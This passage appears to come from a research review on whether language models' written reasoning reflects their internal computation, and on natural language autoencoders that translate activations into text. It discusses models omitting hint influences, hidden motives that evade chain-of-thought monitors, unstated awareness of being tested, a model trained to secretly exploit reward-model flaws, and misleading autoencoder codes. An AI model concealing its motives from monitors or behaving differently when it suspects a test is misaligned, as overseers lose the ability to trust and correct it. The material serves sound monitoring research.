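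They found a direction for each operation by subtracting average activations, as Cox and colleagues did for yes and no, but first applied a transformation that brings out differences between the groups. They then scored new passages by how far the activations lay along each direction. In Qwen3-8B, these scores separated each operation from the rest with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for classifiers that used only word frequencies and 0.72 for one that used only position in the text. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. The directions found in Qwen3-8B also worked on science questions from GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

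The model represented the same word differently depending on the operation around it. Jeong and colleagues compared the layer-by-layer activations of common tokens that occur in two kinds of passage. The two groups were mixed in the early layers, separated by operation in the middle layers, and mixed again near the end. When the researchers stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, its score for the right operation fell, so the model was using the preceding reasoning.

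The directions track what kind of step a passage is, regardless of whether the step is correct, so recalling a formula incorrectly still counts as recall. In solutions with wrong answers, the AUC was 0.96 for passages that contained an error and 0.97 for those that didn't.

This is the most encouraging evidence on written steps for a stable mapping, because the link held across problems, several models and a change of subject. But the labels are also the easiest kind of information for a probe to find. GPT-5 assigned them from the text alone, and a model that processes a sentence about recalling a formula will represent that it is about recalling a formula. A classifier that used the sentences' meaning might have matched the probes, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment on code security. Jeong and colleagues didn't steer or ablate the directions, so it is unknown whether they affect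 the answer. A test could start with Du and colleagues' two self-checks, which would probably get the same label although only one changed the outcome.

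## Why the gap arises

There are at least six plausible explanations for the mismatch between the features that drive a model's answer and the reasons it writes down. They are compatible, and several probably apply at once. But they lead to different predictions about where the mismatch should be largest and whether better training could remove it.

### How much a token can hold

The simplest explanation is that the text has too little room. Take a model whose activations consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, and whose vocabulary has 128,000 tokens:

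bits in one activation = 4,096 × 16 = 65,536

bits in one token ≤ log₂(128,000) ≈ 17

On these figures, an activation holds almost 3,900 times as much information as the token it produces. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) expect models to do some reasoning that never appears in the text, because a forward pass involves billions of computations and ends in a single token.

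The first figure greatly overstates the usable information, though. An activation is a fixed function of the tokens so far, so it can't contain more information than they do. After a 50-token prompt, that is at most 50 × 17 = 850 bits. Developers also often round activations to 8 bits with hardly any loss of accuracy, so much of the stored precision makes little difference. The *MEMENTO* experiment used a random five-digit passcode, which amounts to about 17 bits, or one token's worth, and the researchers could recover only about two thirds of the digits. The stored states surely held other information too, but nobody has shown that they held thousands of tokens' worth.

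The 17 bits are also a maximum. A token that the model was 95% certain to write carries only −log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits.

A complete account of the model's computation would not fit into the written chain of thought. In the GPT-2 dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues used, 64 of 16,384 entries are active at a time. Naming one entry takes 14 bits, so listing all 64 takes 896 bits, or at least 53 tokens at 17 bits each. That list would cover only one layer at one position, and it would leave out how active each entry was.

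Naming a single important cause takes much less text than listing them all. Identifying one of the 30 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about 25 bits, which fit into two tokens. Limited capacity can therefore explain why most features go unmentioned, but not why several hundred words of reasoning leave out the one hint that changed the answer. In Yanda Chen and colleagues' experiment, the texts that omitted hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them.

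A related difficulty, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a transformer distributes its computation over many components working at once, while text is sequential. This may make some mechanisms awkward to describe, though the mechanism for adding 36 and 59 was not.

### Steps the model doesn't need

If a model can find the answer in one forward pass, it doesn't need the written steps. It will probably write them anyway, because it has learned from many worked solutions that steps come before answers. The steps then don't have to match the computation, and an error in them may not affect the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model calculated the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then later added "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. The correct value was 13, and the model never mentioned the discrepancy. Barez and colleagues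 describe this as an error that the model detected and corrected internally, but the model may instead have worked out or recalled the 13 afresh without detecting the error.

If this explanation is right, the mismatch should be largest on questions that are easy for the model, and it should grow as models improve. The probe studies mostly fit this prediction, since probes could decode answers earlier on easy questions and in larger models.

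Models may also benefit somewhat from extra tokens that are irrelevant to the problem. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 leading models multiplication, nested arithmetic and a counting task, and had them answer without written reasoning. When the researchers put the same irrelevant tokens before every answer, many of the models did better, by up to 13 percentage points. The extra positions let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't let it take more steps in sequence, because it doesn't write down intermediate results. This would explain why the gains were smaller than those from an ordinary chain of thought.

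Extra computation can't be the only reason for the gains. In one multiplication test, accuracy rose even when researchers prevented the irrelevant tokens from using anything earlier in the prompt, so the model can't have used those tokens to work on the question.

### Rewards for the answer

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Let x be the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer, and let R(a) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, training moves the model's weights in the direction

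∇J = E[ R(a) · ∇ log P(r, a | x) ]

where J is the average reward and E is the average over the solutions the model writes. The reward R depends only on a. If two kinds of text lead to the right answer equally often, they earn the same reward, even if one names the real cause of the answer and the other doesn't. The formula also raises the probability of everything in a successful text, including sentences that contributed nothing.

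Korbak and colleagues compare written reasoning under this kind of training to activations, since training supervises neither directly and shapes both through what they contribute to the answer. They see this as an advantage for monitoring, because the text can contain things that training would penalize in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave.

If the reward causes the gap, the text should keep what helps the model reach a rewarded answer and omit influences the model doesn't need to mention. Changing the reward should also narrow the gap. *Monitorability Is Trainable* provides some evidence for this. It added a training stage that rewards text for being informative about the model's own output, and tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training that compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three.

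A model's written reasoning can reveal its answer without accurately explaining what caused it. If a model chooses C because a professor favoured it, but writes "The answer is C because of the trade routes", a reader learns which answer the model chose but is misled about why.

Answer-only rewards also can't fully explain the mismatch, because it predates reasoning models. Turpin and colleagues found it in 2023 in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and the five small models that Cox and colleagues probed had no special training in reasoning either. But the omissions in these models' written reasoning may have a different cause. Korbak and colleagues note that when a model writes reasoning only because the prompt asks for it, the text is ordinary output, which training has selected for looking helpful and harmless.

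### Explanations learned from people

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. When people explain how to add 36 and 59, they almost always describe carrying the 1, so the model learns to write that. Many other sums appear without an explanation. For these, training rewards only the correct digits, and the model can learn any method that produces them. Because the model learns to add and to explain addition partly from different examples, its explanation need not match the method it uses.

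If this is right, a model's inaccurate explanations should resemble human ones, and its explanations should be accurate wherever it uses a human method. The addition results fit both predictions, since the schoolbook description was inaccurate for Claude 3.5 Haiku but would have been closer to the truth for Llama 3 8B. The hiring experiments also fit, because people often write "too senior for a mid-level role" when they turn someone down but rarely write that the candidate's name put them off.

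Training on human text also benefits written reasoning. According to Korbak and colleagues, it gives models a "natural language prior", a tendency to use words in their reasoning much as people do, even though a reward for correct answers doesn't require this. Without that tendency, a chain of thought might be as misleading as the shifted Catalan numbers. The tendency keeps the text readable, but it can also lead a model to write a conventional reason for a decision it made for an unconventional one.

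This explanation predicts what an inaccurate account will contain better than it predicts whether an account will be inaccurate. People sometimes write that they went along with an expert's opinion, so models could have learned to write that too from the many examples in their training text.

### Causes a model may be unable to report

A model can report what caused its decision only if some later part of the computation can access that cause and turn it into words, and the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Attention, for example, passes on a weighted mix of information from earlier positions but not the weights themselves. If it puts 80% of the weight on the words "a Stanford professor favours C", the later layers receive a state that leans towards C but may not record that those words were the source.

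The layer where a feature first appears can also matter. If that is layer 34 of 36, only two layers remain to turn the feature into words, both at that position and at later positions that receive it through attention.

There is a well-known parallel in psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own minds. In supporting experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation guessed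 much the same causes as the participants had given.

Turpin and colleagues ran a very similar test, in which they biased the prompt so that the correct option always came in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that the models then often chose the option in that position, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and never mentioned the order in their explanations. The resemblance shows that fluent explanations are possible without access to the cause, though not that people and transformers fail for the same reason.

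The comparison with outsiders suggests a test for language models. If a model can't observe its own mechanisms, it should explain its answers no better than a second model that sees only the same prompt and answer. If it does explain them better, that would be evidence that it has some access to its own mechanisms.

A strong version of the explanation, that models have no access at all to their internal states, is probably wrong. Anthropic's interpretability research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, summarizes *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) as evidence that language models can introspect on such states. That doesn't imply access to every cause of an answer. In the hint experiments, the model can read the hint, just as the shoppers could see where each pair of stockings lay, but it may be unable to detect the hint's effect on its answer.

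Training would also have different effects depending on whether a model lacks access to its own mechanisms or has access but copies human explanations. A model with access could learn better explanations from accurate descriptions of its mechanisms, and might then describe new mechanisms correctly. A model without access could learn to repeat those descriptions but would have to guess about any mechanism they didn't cover.

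### Pressure on the text itself

Developers can also train a model on properties of the written reasoning. The reward then becomes

R(a) + λ · G(r)

where G is a score for the text and λ sets how much it counts. If a change in the wording improves G and leaves the answer alone, training will favour it, whether or not the computation behind the answer has changed.

Training pressure on the written reasoning may have harmless aims. Korbak and colleagues mention shorter text, valid steps, a certain style and the absence of offensive content. The pressure can also arise when the reasoning itself isn't scored. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final response, so training the response to look good may also change the reasoning. If human raters see the reasoning when they judge a response, their opinion of it can affect later rewards. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix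 flaws in their training tasks, they may over time select models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

If training pressure causes the gap, omissions should become more common after the pressure begins and mostly involve content it penalizes, while the corresponding internal features remain. Researchers could check this by comparing versions of a model from before and after. Training pressure can't explain mismatches in models trained without it, so it is at most an additional cause. It can also improve the text, as in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, where the training objective scores the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of supervision could make models reason more safely, and that researchers don't yet know how much pressure they can apply without losing monitorability.

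### What a hard task forces into the text

All six explanations give reasons to expect a mismatch, but there is also a strong reason to expect some agreement. Suppose that a task takes S steps in a row, each of which uses the result of the one before, and that a model can take at most D such steps along any route that avoids written tokens. The chain of steps then has to pass through the text at least

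⌈S / D⌉ − 1

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. If S is 100 and D is 30, that makes three times. A model that wrote nothing, or wrote only irrelevant words, couldn't finish the task.

Korbak and colleagues formulate the externalized reasoning property, which holds that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The architecture guarantees only the first claim. People can understand the text of current models, but heavier training on answers alone could change that, since some earlier models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English.

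S is often hard to determine because it depends on the method. Adding 128 numbers one after another takes 127 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only 7 rounds. A model that has learned the second method may be able to skip the writing that a model using the first method needs. So a task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from its successor.

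*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the argument further in 2025. Emmons and colleagues suggested that monitoring had failed in earlier experiments because the models didn't need a chain of thought to reach their answers, so the text could be a rationalization of an answer they already had. They argued that monitoring works when a task requires the chain of thought. Their own experiments on such tasks supported this, as the monitors almost always detected what they were meant to detect.

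The argument is sound for intermediate results but doesn't extend to motives. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest of twelve travel routes and has an unstated preference for one airline. It may have to write down fares and running totals because later sums depend on them. The preference, however, stays the same throughout. It can come from the model's weights or from its representation of the prompt, which attention makes available at every later position. Applying the preference takes very few steps each time and might, for example, make a favourable remark about that airline's schedule slightly more likely. No later step needs the preference in writing, so the agent can write all the fares correctly and never mention the preference.

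A motive is more likely to show in the chain of thought if acting on it requires planning. If the agent had to work out how to get an expensive booking past an auditor, that plan would have intermediate results too. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to involve such planning, but they consider it an open question whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning.

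### Necessary reasoning that omits a cause

Bürger and colleagues tested whether an influence can go unmentioned in reasoning that the model really needs. They distinguish four cases, each stricter than the one before:

- The model may not need the text at all.
- The model needs the text to reach its answer.
- The model also needs the text for the influence to take effect.
- The influence requires several forward passes in a row that are mainly devoted to it.

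In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid patients from 22 details such as age, sex and laboratory values, choosing from ten conditions. The researchers removed one detail at a time from the prompt and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis, using 1,000 chains of thought for each version. Let p₁ be this rate with the detail and p₀ the rate without it. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the detail is then at least

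(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on that detail. To make sure the written reasoning was necessary, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. They also required the detail to make a difference of more than 8 percentage points, which excludes most differences due to chance.

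The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. A language model then checked whether each text used the detail in its reasoning or only repeated it from the prompt, and the texts almost never used it. In a second medical test with 48 diseases, the patient's sex and age also had much more influence than the texts indicated.

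The researchers then tested whether the detail influenced the answer directly, without passing through the written reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail and found the earliest point after which the model's answer no longer changed. At that point they added the detail to the prompt, keeping the text and the model's internal states for it unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The test may understate the direct effect somewhat, because the answer is harder to change once the text has settled it. But the gap is large, so most of the influence must have passed through reasoning that didn't mention the detail.

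This is hard to explain by saying that the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues offer three other possibilities. The detail may slightly bias many steps, as Bogdan and colleagues proposed that hints do. The model may use it implicitly, for example by applying a different normal range to a woman's laboratory results without saying why. Or the model may reason about the detail internally without mentioning it. The second possibility is fairly benign, since a doctor might do the same and another doctor could tell from the text which range the model used.

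The method gives a minimum number of answers that depended on the patient's sex, but it can't identify which ones. It also tests only for omissions, so a model that called every detail influential would get a perfect score. It therefore informs P(M | C) but not P(C | M), and a mapping needs both. The evidence is also limited to four models with at most 31 billion parameters, and to medical diagnosis as a stand-in for misbehaviour.

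The experiment covers the first three of the four cases. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable in the fourth, where the influence itself requires a long stretch of reasoning. They think Emmons and colleagues' tasks were probably of this kind, which would make the two sets of results consistent.

### How models are changing

Models' need to write out their reasoning helps protect monitoring, but this protection could weaken if future models can do more without writing. The November 2026 lifecycle study by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined how a model's development affects its ability to work without writing and its control over its chain of thought.

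One of the factors they examined was the perplexity of the base model, meaning the model as it is after learning to predict text and before any further training. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards, because most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at prediction.

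The lifecycle study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to the architecture add to this. Either improvement can make text unnecessary for a task. A model that predicts better may recall more facts directly or have learned shorter methods, which reduces S, the number of steps it needs. An architecture that runs some layers repeatedly increases D, the number of steps the model can take without writing.

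draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the link with perplexity is strong and consistent, and it holds after the base models have had further training. The post asks all leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. If the link continues to hold, progress on the most basic measure of a language model will steadily reduce the number of tasks that force it to write.

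Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's finding is more direct evidence, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Lindsey gives these developments as one reason his team now puts more effort into monitoring activations.

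The evidence on models' control over their written reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on ordinary problems that came with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. The leading models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote that they were failing to comply but kept failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, but reinforcement learning seemed to reduce it. In one open model trained on mathematics, the compliance rate fell more than tenfold.

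By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that both reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models can increase control. This doesn't strictly contradict the March result on training, which came from a single open model learning mathematics, a task that doesn't reward following instructions about style. Training on a wider range of tasks could well have the opposite effect. Models that learn from other models' output may also see many more examples of written reasoning in different styles. Whatever the explanation, the low scores from March can no longer be assumed to hold for newer models.

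A model's control over its chain of thought matters mainly for the last of the six explanations, because pressure on the text can only produce changes the model is able to make. As models get better at reasoning without text, the second explanation applies to more tasks. Neither trend has much effect on the other four, which would apply even if models stopped improving.

### The explanations compared

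| Explanation | What it predicts | How the prediction has fared |
|---|---|---|
| A token holds far less than an activation | Most features go unmentioned, and longer texts omit less | The first part is almost certainly true. Texts that omitted a hint were longer, and naming one cause takes few tokens. |
| One forward pass is enough | The mismatch is largest on easy questions and grows as models improve | Probe studies mostly agree. Bürger and colleagues found omissions in text that the model needed. |
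| Training rewards only the answer | Text leaves out causes that don't help the answer, and a different reward helps | A reward for informative text improved monitorability. The mismatch also occurs in models without special training in reasoning. |
| Models learn to explain from people | Inaccurate explanations resemble human ones | The addition and hiring cases fit. It doesn't predict well when an explanation will be inaccurate. |
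| A model lacks access to its mechanisms | A model explains its own answers no better than an outsider would | There is evidence of some introspection, which counts against a complete lack of access. |
| Training puts pressure on the text | Omissions increase after the pressure begins and concern what it penalizes | It can't explain omissions in models that had no such training. Newer models may be able to control their text better. |

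## Translating activations into text

A model's written reasoning may omit a cause because the model has no access to it, or because nothing in training rewarded mentioning it. Some researchers therefore train a second model to read the first one's activations and describe them in English. This method doesn't rely on a sparse autoencoder's fixed dictionary of features, which can differ between training runs. But a language model also learned to write these descriptions, so they need checking just as a chain of thought does.

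### From activation to text and back

The best-known tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation h takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only z and has to produce an activation, AR(z), as close as possible to h. Training reduces the squared error

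L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where E is the average over many activations and the explanations written for them. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because the researchers have the correct output, h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples words and the error can't pass back through a sampled word. It writes several explanations of one activation, each explanation z receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

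Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, and in some early runs it turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both models a warm start before the reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" there, and the two models train on pairs of activations and these summaries. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning, they also penalize the verbalizer more the further its word probabilities move from those it had after the warm start.

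The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each takes activations from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Unstated suspicions of a test

Anthropic has used the tool mainly to look for things that Claude doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that a task is a test. A model with that suspicion may behave better than it would in real use.

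Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grading model check the explanations for signs of test awareness. They flagged a response if even one explanation showed such signs. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports how often the explanations showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the written text never mentioned a test.

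The method flags a response if even one of its 50 explanations is positive, so rare false alarms would add up. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the method would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of responses. It flags few real conversations, so false alarms must be far rarer than that in ordinary use, but they could be more common on text that merely looks like a benchmark.

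The method can also miss cases where Claude believes it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than reading the written text did, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand rarely include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is in a test.

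### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it secretly exploited them. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An AI agent had to work out the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

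Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, it did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not the idea of exploiting the reward model.

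### Invented details and cost

The explanations contain many false statements. For the poem about the carrot and the rabbit, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about its details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

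Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so they read explanations for recurring themes. They established this only for claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the transcript, unlike claims about what the model was thinking.

The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning ran for a day and a half on 16 H100 processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which an agent's transcript can easily exceed.

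### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that false details in the text result from the training objective itself, rather than from insufficient training. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that identifies it, but that text can be wrong about what the activation does.

They imagine an explanation which says that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Likewise, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the former hints at why the model was thinking of it.

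A small example shows how far text and meaning can come apart. Suppose an activation has only two possible values, (1, 0) when the model is about to refuse a request and (0, 1) when it is about to comply. Three pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor have each settled on a different convention:

| Convention | Text for (1, 0), before refusing | Text for (0, 1), before complying | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
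| Accurate | "about to refuse" | "about to comply" | 0 |
| Code words | "banana" | "teapot" | 0 |
| Swapped | "about to comply" | "about to refuse" | 0 |

All three pairs have an FVE of 1 because each reconstructor has learned its partner's convention. The code words are useless to a human reader, and the swapped text is worse because it looks fine and can mislead them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let σ be any reversible rule that replaces one text with another. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the rule before reading, then

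AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The reconstruction is the same for every σ, so no score based on it can show which convention a pair uses. The shifted Catalan numbers followed a rule of this kind.

The warm start and the penalty make the text more like Claude's summaries. These are fairly reliable about the topic of a passage, but Claude can only guess at what another model does with it. Zhang and Turner tested how much the summaries matter by having Claude write false ones. The resulting autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with normal summaries. But Claude judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other. Even with normal summaries, reinforcement learning had reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

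Training did remove irrelevant content. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, the theme had almost vanished from the explanations after 200 steps. The false claims probably survived because they still carried information. They tended to stay near the topic of the passage and usually quoted its last word correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can be wrong even when FVE is high. It is a poor guide to how often Anthropic's explanations are wrong, because its autoencoders were small and much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

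*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested explanations from another Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but most specific details seem to have little effect on the reconstruction score.

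It is less clear whether real autoencoders develop private codes. Dingeto found them in all five standard runs on artificial data, where the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in Claude's autoencoders, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on an exact word, like "banana", but weaker evidence against a swapped convention, because a reconstructor that has learned to treat "about to comply" as a sign of refusal would probably treat "going to say yes" the same way.

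### What steering can settle

Researchers can get around this limitation by editing an explanation and using the edit to steer the model. The reconstructor turns both the original and the edited text into activations, and the difference gives a direction:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z)

h' = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

In the example above, changing "about to refuse" to "about to comply" under the accurate convention gives Δ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), which pushes the model towards complying, as the edited text implies. Under the swapped convention, the text before a refusal is "about to comply". Changing it to "about to refuse" gives the same Δ, so the model becomes more likely to comply even though the edited text implies that it will refuse. Steering therefore exposes a swapped convention that the reconstruction score doesn't reveal.

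Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation to change how the model ended a line of the poem. The original explanation, taken at the line break after "grab it", mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model toward the edited version at that one token. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked reliably on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

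Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may just have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation at one token of the system prompt to say that even numbers were penalized. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The edit didn't name an odd number, so it seems to have changed something that the choice depended on. However, the model's behaviour changes with the size of the reward, and the experiment doesn't replicate on the public version of the model.

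The paper also checks some explanations without steering. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations referred to that language long before the model wrote any of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they found such examples. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

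Šekrst and Geld accept the steering results but note that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also argue that the results don't establish what kind of state was changed. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" could alter a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards even numbers, and each would change behaviour in the same way. Steering therefore largely resolves the worry about code words for the few claims researchers have tested, but it only partly resolves whether the explanation describes the state's role correctly.

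The answer is weakest for test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that measured awareness is higher on evaluations than in real use, rises and falls when they steer the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and tends to fall when they make prompts more realistic. A state that only reflected how artificial a prompt looks would pass all three checks. Šekrst and Geld propose using edit-and-steer routinely and marking any claim that has no effect on the reconstruction as unverified. For test awareness, researchers could change "this is a safety evaluation" to "this is a real user" in the explanation and see whether Claude then behaves differently.

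### Do the explanations name causes?

An explanation can map features to reasons only if it correctly identifies the causes of a decision. Several studies have tested whether explanations do this in cases where the cause is known.

Denamganaï began with an easier task. A language model read an explanation of an activation from the end of a conversation and had to pick out a true statement about the conversation from false variants that changed one or two claims. Some of these can be guessed without any evidence, so he compared each score with the score for an explanation from the wrong conversation:

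gain = (score − score with the wrong explanation) / (1 − score with the wrong explanation)

With explanations from Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615, compared with 0.563 for the wrong explanations, a gain of 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was about 25%. With the transcript instead of the explanation, the gain was between 92% and 100%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect if they identify an activation more than they describe it.

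He then tested the models with hints, using questions they answered without written reasoning. In some prompts, the hint changed the answer. In others, it pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. A reader can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart without seeing how the model answers when the hint is removed. A linear probe could distinguish them from the activation just before the answer, but the explanations of that activation never mentioned the hint. The activation therefore contained relevant information that the explanations left out, though the model may not have used it.

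*Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. Researchers edited prompts to find out which features changed a model's behaviour, and a predictor had to guess the effect of each edit. It found that none of three activation-based tools improved on a predictor that had only the transcript. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature and the behaviour. But where an edit changed the behaviour, the text from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated that the feature caused it in only 0.6% of cases. This is close to what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. A reader learns that the model represented the professor and chose C, but not that one led to the other.

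Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest that an activation may not contain the information needed to tell whether a hint caused a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a mark on the correct option, followed by one with the mark on a wrong option, and used explanations of the model's activations to judge whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, and an activation from a single run may contain little about that. If so, translating one activation cannot replace an experiment that removes the hint.

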